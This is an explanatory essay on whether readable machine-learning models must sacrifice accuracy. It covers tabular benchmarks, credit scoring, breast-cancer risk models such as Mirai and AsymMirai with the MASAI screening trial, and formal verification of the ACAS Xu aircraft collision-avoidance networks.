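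CART can fail badly. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition holds for a random half of them. A tree with three questions would get every case right. But neither condition predicts default by itself, so asking about either one first doesn't improve the measure CART uses to choose questions.

Programs for optimised sparse trees evaluate the tree as a whole, looking for the lowest total of training errors plus a penalty for each leaf. They discard a family of trees once they can prove that none of them could beat the best tree so far. Rudin says that such programs now take seconds or minutes even on large data sets, and that some can list every good sparse tree. She thinks Breiman gave trees a B for prediction because he wrongly attributed CART's limits to trees in general.

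The evidence for that explanation is weak. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional trees with GOSDT, an optimised-tree program that Rudin helped to develop, on 79 problems with two possible outcomes. GOSDT's better search produced much smaller trees, which are easier to read, but they took roughly 100 times as long to fit and were slightly less accurate than the conventional trees. GOSDT has to turn every number into yes-or-no variables first, which may reduce its accuracy.

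Rudin's other, more convincing explanation is that Breiman's idea of a simple model was limited to trees and linear models. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall steadily with age. A GAM can also show risk that falls with age and then levels off, as released prisoners' risk of reoffending does.

Readable models can also become more accurate because people can correct them. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped her team fix errors in the data, which raised accuracy.

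### Comparisons on many data sets

Generalized additive models (GAMs), which are readable, do about as well on average as opaque models on tabular data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared nine GAM methods with a random forest and boosted trees on ten data sets from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. The boosted trees and two versions of the explainable boosting machine, a type of GAM, did best. The average AUCs of the top four GAM methods were within 0.2% of one another.

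Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, testing seven kinds of GAM and seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on such data. GAMs could still be less accurate on some of the data sets under that conclusion.

The INSEAD researchers compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 data sets, in areas that included pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of the data sets, a readable model was no less accurate than an opaque one. Readable models lost accuracy on the other three in ten or so, so the trade-off does exist, but choosing an opaque model would usually not improve accuracy.

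The losses can be large when the effect of one variable depends on another. *BAM* includes results for explainable boosting machines with and without pair terms. The table compares them with linear models on two of the paper's six data sets. For bicycle rentals, it gives the root mean squared error, roughly the size of a typical prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Hourly bicycle rentals, error | Diabetes, AUC |
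|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| GAM, single curves only | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| GAM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

On the diabetes data from 70,692 people, the choice of model hardly matters. On the rentals, adding pairs to the GAM halves the error, probably because the busy hours differ between working days and weekends. A single CART tree, with an error of 58.6, also easily beats the GAM without pairs. An analyst who tried only single curves would have concluded that readable models had to be much less accurate on the rentals.

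Billa and colleagues' study is the largest of these, with 16 readable methods and 216 data sets, but it includes no opaque models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable one. The choice among readable models mattered more for predicting a number than for predicting one of two outcomes. On the 79 problems with two outcomes, the methods' scores overlapped heavily, although the explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, an old method, was clearly behind. On the 137 problems that involved predicting a number, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and linear models were near the bottom.

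#### Newer opaque models

Opaque models for tables have improved too. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, so it can make predictions on a new table with little or no further training. *TabArena* (2025) ranks such models against others using Elo ratings, a system from chess, and counts how often each comes first. It uses 51 data sets chosen from 1,053 candidates.

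The top rating, 1569, went to RealMLP, an ordinary neural network that the testers had tuned and combined with copies of itself. Boosted trees from the LightGBM program reached 1532. The foundation model TabPFNv2 scored only 1414 but came first on 11 data sets, more than any other model in the top fifteen.

The fifteen highest-rated entries on TabArena were all opaque. This counts against Rudin's 2025 remark that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems, although TabArena is not limited to noisy problems. But Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much. RealMLP's 155-point lead over TabPFNv2 means it should win about 71% of their contests, but its margins could be tiny.

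*TabPFN-3* (2026) presents a newer foundation model and tests it on the same 51 data sets. The rivals it names are boosted trees, deep networks, an automatic model-builder and other foundation models. None of them is readable, so the comparison shows which opaque model performs best, but not how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing a GAM.

#### When conditions change

Most of these comparisons test models on data from the same source as the training data, but lenders have to predict what will happen after interest rates, lending policies or the economy have changed. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou et al., 2026) shows when a linear model would do better than a complex one after such changes.

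Imagine that risk is a straight line plus a more complicated pattern. The flexible model has learned both parts perfectly, and the linear model only the line. After conditions change, the line is the same, but the complicated pattern is only c times as strong as before. If S is the pattern's average squared size, then

flexible model's squared error − linear model's squared error = (1 − 2c) S.

The linear model is more accurate if less than half of the pattern remains after the change. If the linear relationship itself changes, both models become less accurate. Testing on randomly held-out records cannot detect these effects, because those records come from before the change.

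Billa and colleagues similarly trained models on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested them on the remaining quarter. The explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression still performed best, ahead of the linear models. So readable models do not have to be linear to cope with at least this kind of change.

### Whether people understand readable models better

In all of these studies, the researchers decided in advance which kinds of model count as readable. In *It’s Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether people understand those models better. The 168 participants who worked in education saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and the 168 who worked in property saw models that predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

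Each participant worked with one opaque and one readable model, in random order. The opaque model was a random forest, sometimes with explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the input variables. The readable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. Participants also saw each variable's overall importance in the model. They then had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the model's most important variable.

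On both tasks, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable and opaque models, though participants rated the readable models as more confusing. The education group predicted outputs best when they had a random forest without a SHAP explanation. People who saw a decision tree often named the top question as the most important variable, even when it was not.

This is a good reason to doubt that people can understand a tree diagram without an explanation. But the participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and Bell and colleagues admit that the wording of the second task confused some of them. The tasks also measured whether people could predict a model's output, not whether they could find a fault in it. The Pittsburgh doctors could see that the pneumonia rule about asthma was dangerous without having to predict the rules' output.

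In the same study, the gap in accuracy between opaque and readable models depended heavily on how accuracy was measured. On the housing data, the best opaque model classified about 89% of houses correctly and the best readable one about 88%. But Bell and colleagues assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured what share of the houses in each model's top quarter were actually expensive. By this measure, the opaque model scored 85% and the best readable model 78%, a difference of nearly 400 correct choices in a dataset of 21,613 houses. On the student data, the best models of each kind tied at 77%.

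Lenders also usually approve applicants whose scores meet a cut-off. Two models with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly at that cut-off.

### Images and language

Rudin does not extend her claim to images and language, which have little noise of this kind. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex enough model can in principle get nearly every answer right. In the example above, removing the noise restores the full four-point gap.

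*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compared models that infer a customer's rating from the text of their review. Here too, the less interpretable models generally did better, though there were exceptions. Some researchers are now trying to build readable models for language as well.

How noisy a problem is also depends on the data the model has. Two borrowers who look identical on a short credit report may look different in several years of bank transactions. If lenders collect more detailed records, defaults will become more predictable, and complex models may gain an advantage they lack on the FICO data.

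### Giving reasons for a refusal

According to INSEAD Knowledge, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to be able to explain a refusal. A lender cannot meet this duty just by showing that its black-box model passed every test, because an error rate describes applicants as a group and doesn't explain why any one of them was rejected.

A legal duty to give reasons does not require a particular type of model, so INSEAD Knowledge seems to go too far in saying that readable models are the only option where the law requires explanations. FICO itself ran a competition for black boxes with explanations attached. But a post-hoc explanation may give the applicant reasons that the model did not use. With a scorecard, the lender can look up where the applicant lost the most points, and those are the actual reasons for the low score.

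Even a correct and readable explanation for refusing a loan depends on which model the lender chose. An equally accurate model from the same Rashomon set might have approved the borrower, and noise makes such disagreements more likely. Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average rate at which two models in the set disagree. With θ = 0.01, the limit is about 15% of cases if the best model is wrong 6% of the time, and about 43% if it is wrong 28% of the time. The actual rate may be much lower.

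## Mammography: clinical trials in place of explanations

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, which is usually four X-ray pictures, two of each breast from different angles. Software can search the pictures for an existing cancer or use them to predict whether one will appear in the next few years. Rudin does not extend her claim about readable models to images. Predicting a future cancer is a mixed case, because the input is an image but the problem is also noisy, since only one of two women with similar mammograms may go on to develop cancer.

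### Mirai and a readable substitute

Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. They trained it on 210,819 screening examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*. An image network turns each of the four pictures in an examination into a grid of numerical features. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, combines the features and estimates the woman's clinical risk factors. The last layer adds risk for each successive year, so the five-year prediction cannot be lower than the four-year one.

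*AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison in which Mirai had an AUC of 0.67 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard risk model that uses facts such as family history. But nobody knew what Mirai was responding to in the mammograms.

In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, ran Mirai on public data sets with pictures of only one breast per woman. Mirai needs both, so they filled in the missing side with a mirror image, and Mirai rated all of these women low-risk. They then mirrored one side of complete examinations, and Mirai still predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. Mirai evidently depends on differences between the left and right breasts.

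The team built AsymMirai around this finding. It keeps Mirai's image network but replaces everything after it with a short calculation. The program compares the features at each place in the left breast with those at the matching place in the right. It then finds the small window, covering 1/25 of the picture, where the two differ most. It does this once for each viewing angle and averages the two results:

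risk score = ½ (max d₁(w) + max d₂(w))

Here d₁(w) is the left–right difference inside window w in the pictures from above, and d₂(w) is the same for the angled pictures. Each maximum is over all window positions. Mirai gives a separate prediction for each of the five years, while AsymMirai gives one score for all five.

Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients from Emory University's breast-imaging collection. The analyses at longer horizons include fewer patients, because the researchers needed to know what had happened to each woman by then.

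| Cancer within | Patients | Mirai, AUC | AsymMirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The one-year scores are hard to interpret, since some of those cancers were probably already present at the time of the mammogram.

Donnelly and colleagues call the two models' performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same women, and a paired comparison shows a significant difference at every horizon. The five-year gap of 0.05 is nearly as large as Mirai's lead of 0.06 over Tyrer-Cuzick, although that lead was measured in a different group of women.

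Readability also seems to have reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. For African American patients, the five-year AUC fell from 0.68 with Mirai to 0.61 with AsymMirai. For white patients it fell from 0.74 to 0.70, and for women under 50 it barely changed. These subgroup figures are less precise than the overall ones.

### What a radiologist can follow

AsymMirai displays its result as a heat map with a red box around the window that produced the score. Unlike a saliency map, the box marks the exact area used in the calculation, so a radiologist can see when a score comes from a part of the image that should not affect it.

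Donnelly and colleagues present three women whom AsymMirai rated at moderate or high risk but who did not develop cancer. One had breast implants, and an image left out the implant on one side only. Another's breast was badly positioned, and the third had harmless calcium deposits. Mirai correctly gave the woman with implants a low score, but it put the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles of risk, and its output gave no sign of a problem. However, the researchers knew the outcomes when they chose these examples, and they did not test whether radiologists reading new mammograms would know which scores to discount.

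AsymMirai still gets its features from Mirai's own image network, whose workings nobody can follow, so the box shows where the breasts differ but not what kind of difference affected the prediction.

AsymMirai does not fully explain Mirai either. The correlation between their scores is about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for about half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain Mirai's score for a woman when the two models disagree.

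They also found 549 women in whom the red box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. Among the 183 with enough follow-up, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92, far above its usual 0.68. But only five of the 549 women developed cancer, and the researchers chose the cut-off for "nearly the same place" after seeing which one worked, so the result needs confirmation on other patients. If it is confirmed, radiologists would know which of AsymMirai's scores to trust, and Mirai offers no equivalent.

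### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers tested Transpara, a commercial program for detecting cancers already present. They measured what happened when radiologists used it, without trying to find out how it produces its scores.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening, and later excluded 19 of them. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The program also helped the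 radiologists spot suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
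|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers, total | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the top row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel. It also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per mammogram to about 1.1. Detection rose without radiologists calling back many more healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, with false alarms at 1.5% in both.

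Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credits AI-assisted screening with a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it met that goal narrowly.

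Each group had about 53,000 women. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 265 in the other, a difference of 75. If all of those extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 75 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer (82 against 93). Some of the gap may be due to chance differences between the groups. The remaining extra cancers would have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused trouble.

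The expert panel thinks the extra detection is a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but small cancers are also the ones most likely to be harmless. The next screening round would provide better evidence. If AI-supported screening finds dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer of them in that group next time.

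Despite these doubts, MASAI provides evidence about outcomes that AsymMirai's heat maps cannot. It compared women screened in two ways, and the screening that included an opaque program did at least as well, with far less work for radiologists.

### The argument for trials over explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge opaque software by clinical trials. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) sets out his argument. Medicine and deep learning can both produce things that work before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, and they accept such drugs because trials have established the benefits. So demanding to know how software works after it has passed the same kind of trial would be a double standard.

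London adds that explanations in medicine are often wrong, and that trusting them has harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a theory about the disease implied that this would keep it from returning. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory.

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients low-risk looks like a counterexample, but London replies that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision on which nobody had tested it. On this view, researchers should test a system on the exact decision it will support, and regulators should then restrict it to that use. The pneumonia model's held-out test did not meet this requirement, but a trial of its advice about whom to send home would have.

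Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations. According to Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), their main objection to heat maps is that they show which area mattered to the network but not what about that area mattered. Doctors tend to assume that the network responded to whatever they see there themselves. The three researchers therefore want "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear more of the errors.

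Their objection also applies partly to AsymMirai. Its red box accurately reflects the model's calculation, unlike many of the heat maps they criticise, but the radiologist still has to guess what was different about the tissue inside the box.

### Replies from Rudin, Holm, and Grote and Buchholz

Rudin agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but her remedy is a readable model, which she thinks need not be less accurate. For mammograms, her own group's results count against this so far, since AsymMirai was less accurate than Mirai at every horizon. Her stronger point is that a trial doesn't help a radiologist judge an individual patient's score. With AsymMirai, a radiologist can notice that a badly positioned breast has produced a high score before anyone acts on it.

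Holm's objection is about what doctors owe patients. He borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right but not why it recommends this operation over the alternatives, so Holm thinks she cannot make a properly informed choice. He accepts that a doctor may sometimes rely on a validated system without an explanation, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

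Holm's objection has less force against the use of AI in MASAI. The program determined how many radiologists would look at a mammogram and marked areas for them to examine. A woman called back for more tests can learn the reason from the radiologist and from the tests. The objection applies better to Mirai. If a clinic used Mirai's score to tell one woman to come back in six months and another to wait three years, no biopsy could confirm a cancer that does not yet exist, and both women might reasonably ask for reasons.

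Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that there is a real trade-off only when no available model is both accurate and understandable, and neither quality clearly matters more for the task. The first condition fails in predicting rearrest, where a three-rule model is as accurate as COMPAS. The second fails for AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, because scientists want the most accurate predictions they can get and can check them by experiment.

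Grote and Buchholz treat medical images as a harder case, in which a model's accuracy and understandability both matter. They suggest hybrid models that build medical knowledge into a deep network. Their example is a 2021 model from Rudin's group that judges whether a lump in a mammogram is cancerous by comparing the lump's edges with typical examples. Radiologists had marked the edges in some of the training images.

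There is little evidence for Grote and Buchholz's claim that this model comes close to the best available accuracy. In his earlier paper, Grote reported an AUC of 0.91 for radiologists and about 0.84 for the model, and noted that it was unclear how an unrestricted deep network would compare. Donnelly and colleagues did compare a similar hybrid, AsymMirai, with an unrestricted network, and the unrestricted network was more accurate. Grote and Buchholz also acknowledge that calling hybrids interpretable changes the meaning of the word, since most of the network is still too complex to follow.

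Nobody has yet shown that the first condition fails for cancer prediction. The second may well fail for the task in MASAI, although Grote and Buchholz do not discuss the trial. A radiologist read every mammogram anyway, so the program mainly had to rank them accurately, and a readable program that ranked them less accurately would have been a worse choice.

### How far a trial's result extends

Grote's main criticism of London is that trial results carry over less well for software than for drugs. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another if the patients are similar, but a network can fail in a different hospital in the same city because the cameras, patients or data labelling differ. Grote cites a program that outperformed eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that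 the program could not grade.

Mirai's accuracy has varied in this way. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports concordance indices of 0.76 to 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. The concordance index is similar to the AUC but also accounts for how soon each cancer appears, and 0.5 again means guessing. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an index of only 0.63 among Mexican women. The index was 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on IMS machines, but so few women developed cancer that this difference could be due to chance. Most of the Emory mammograms also came from Hologic machines.

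MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists in a single country's screening programme, Sweden's. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads a mammogram, so AI support would save much less work, and its effect on detection could be larger or smaller. The result also depends on how radiologists respond to the software. Grote cites evidence that junior doctors tend to defer to such systems. The Swedish radiologists used Transpara for about 20 months during the trial, and their habits may change after years of relying on it.

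Even a trial this large can provide little evidence about small groups. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, which is reassuring for large groups of women. But if women with a particular kind of implant made up 1% of the participants, about 530 of them would have been in the AI group, and at the overall rate fewer than one interval cancer would be expected among them. If the software missed twice as many cancers in these women, the trial would not have detected it, and the average could still have improved.

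A readable model does not solve this problem. Mirai and AsymMirai are both less accurate for African American patients than for white patients, and the researchers found this by calculating the AUC for each group, not by looking at red boxes. They attribute the gap to Mirai's image network. Only 3.75% of its training data came from African American patients, compared with 42% of the data at Emory.

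Understanding a model did help reveal a different fault. Because Donnelly and colleagues knew that AsymMirai compared matching places in the two breasts, they could see that poor positioning would cause false alarms. A hospital could check for this before using either model by shifting one image slightly and seeing whether the score jumps. As with the asthma rule, understanding part of how one model works can help someone write a test that also applies to an opaque one.

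Software is updated faster than trials can evaluate it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), and its final results appeared almost five years after the first women joined. *Performance across different versions* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, at 44.5% against 45.0%.

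Under MASAI's rules, version 2.1 would therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but more than half of the interval cancers would still go to only one. Comparing versions on stored images is quick and cheap, and a hospital could repeat it for every update, but it cannot measure how radiologists would behave with the new scores. A hospital that installs version 2.1 today has only stored-image evidence for it, because the trial tested the old version.

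## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification on a small enough neural network instead of relying on trials or test sets. They developed much of the technique on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions with other aircraft.

ACAS Xu gives advice once a second. Its seven inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advice. The output is one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

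The designers computed the advice in advance. For every situation on a large grid, a program scored each instruction by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The resulting table takes over 2 GB, too much for many certified aircraft computers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a proposed replacement of 45 small neural networks, one for each pairing of a previous instruction (five options) with a value of the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude (nine options). Together the networks take less than 3 MB.

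The table gives engineers the exact output required for every situation on the grid, a specification that the builders of the pneumonia model and Mirai never had. But aircraft also fly between the grid points, where a network's output could be wrong without anyone noticing. Though earlier developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a faulty output somewhere in a continuous range.

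### Why each unit doubles the number of cases

Each of the 45 networks has 300 units, arranged in six layers. A unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A unit passes a positive sum through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Everything else in the network is linear. If someone knew whether each unit's sum was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can quickly work out whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

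Proof is difficult because the side depends on the input. One unit gives two cases, two units give four, and 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some combinations are impossible for a given range of inputs, but a proof also has to show that they are impossible.

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, so it can be very slow, like the search for the best decision tree. Their proof turns a hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", in which each variable can be true or false. The task is to find out whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

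Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not C" is 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, a single ReLU can work out whether the clause is true:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If at least one of the three parts is 1, the maximum is 0 and y is 1; otherwise y is 0. The network adds the y values of all n clauses, so its output is n exactly when every clause is true. A program that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and some extra units handle this.

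This result is about the worst case. The networks engineers want to check may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, whose name combines ReLU and simplex, checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. If it finds one, engineers have a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

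Its main trick is to treat the value entering a unit and the value leaving it as two separate variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network in which one unit receives x, another receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
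2. The output has to equal the sum of the values leaving the two units, so it sets the value leaving the first unit to 0.5.
3. The value entering that unit is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU rule. It raises the entering value to 0.5.
4. That entering value is x, so x must be 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5, and the value leaving it is correctly 0.

All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex never had to go through the four combinations of cases.

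It splits a unit into two cases only when repairs keep failing, after five attempts on the same unit in the experiments. It also keeps recalculating the range of values each variable can take. Once a unit's input can only be positive, or only negative, the unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. The best of the five answered three questions. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

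### What Katz and colleagues proved

They then checked ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system should have. One was that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the output is never "clear of conflict". Another was that if an intruder is close and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right". The table shows six of the ten.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
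|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder close, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
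| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had also shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property turned out to be a poor specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked. They later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous instruction. That may be reasonable, but it means people revised their idea of correct behaviour after seeing what the networks did.

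The proofs also have a technical gap. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and kept them small, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Researchers have since built faster tools that can verify much larger networks, including image classifiers, but network size was only part of the problem for aircraft.

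### From single outputs to whole encounters

The property about an intruder straight ahead is much narrower than a guarantee that the aircraft will get out of the way. It applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. They are then closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same altitude they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time.

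Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe such properties as "only sanity checks". The properties are open-loop, meaning that they concern one input and one output, but a series of individually sensible turns can still end in a collision. Whether it does depends on the closed loop, in which the network gives an instruction, the aircraft turns, and a second later the network gives another instruction for the new situation.

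Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop is safe for the same 45 networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every instruction immediately. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet at the same altitude.

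Bak and Tran rounded each situation to a grid before passing it to the network, so that any region contained only finitely many possible inputs and they could run the network on each one. This avoids analysing ReLUs and works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few input variables.

They also worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous instruction. For each group, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the necessary instruction. It then went back another second, and so on. If no earlier positions remain, the collisions in that group cannot happen. If the program gets back to a starting position, it has found a route to a collision.

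Bak and Tran replayed each route with the original networks and no rounding, because the rounding might have caused the collision. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, the program halved the grid spacing and tried again. They proved that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

It usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the unmanned aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder is coming up from behind at 1,100. They start almost 12 miles apart, and the unmanned aircraft has already crossed the intruder's path. If neither turned, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. But after seven seconds the network's output changes to "weak right" and stays there for most of the next minute. The aircraft turns nearly 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and after about a minute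 the two are 254 feet apart.

In another case, the output switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. The angle to the intruder had just passed the point directly behind the aircraft, so the input jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder had barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. They analysed only the networks, so their results don't show whether the original table would have caused the same collisions.

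Simulations rarely find these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at the same altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. Nearly all of these collisions involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. The unmanned aircraft's highest speed in any of them was 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882. When the altitudes were converging, only about one in fourteen batches of 1.5 million simulations found a collision. Developers also usually judge a system by whether it reduces the total number of collisions. A system can do that and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, as with the aircraft that turned back.

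### Why other researchers proved similar systems safe

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had proved closed-loop safety for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, their own simplified, open-source imitations of early ACAS designs. VerticalCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend rather than turn.

They divided the possible situations into small cells and used a verification tool to find every instruction the networks could give anywhere in each cell. Working forwards in time, they calculated all the cells the aircraft could reach from each cell a second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The final set contained no collisions. The method includes some situations that could not occur, so a proof of safety is reliable, but a failure to prove safety does not show that the system is unsafe.

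Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The final proof guaranteed that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only when the unmanned aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. When Julian and Kochenderfer made the speeds equal, they could no longer prove safety. They also could not prove it with a 5% error in the measured position or, for the original networks, with even a little variation in how fast the aircraft turned. For networks retrained to give more alerts, they could prove safety with a variation of 0.2 degrees per second.

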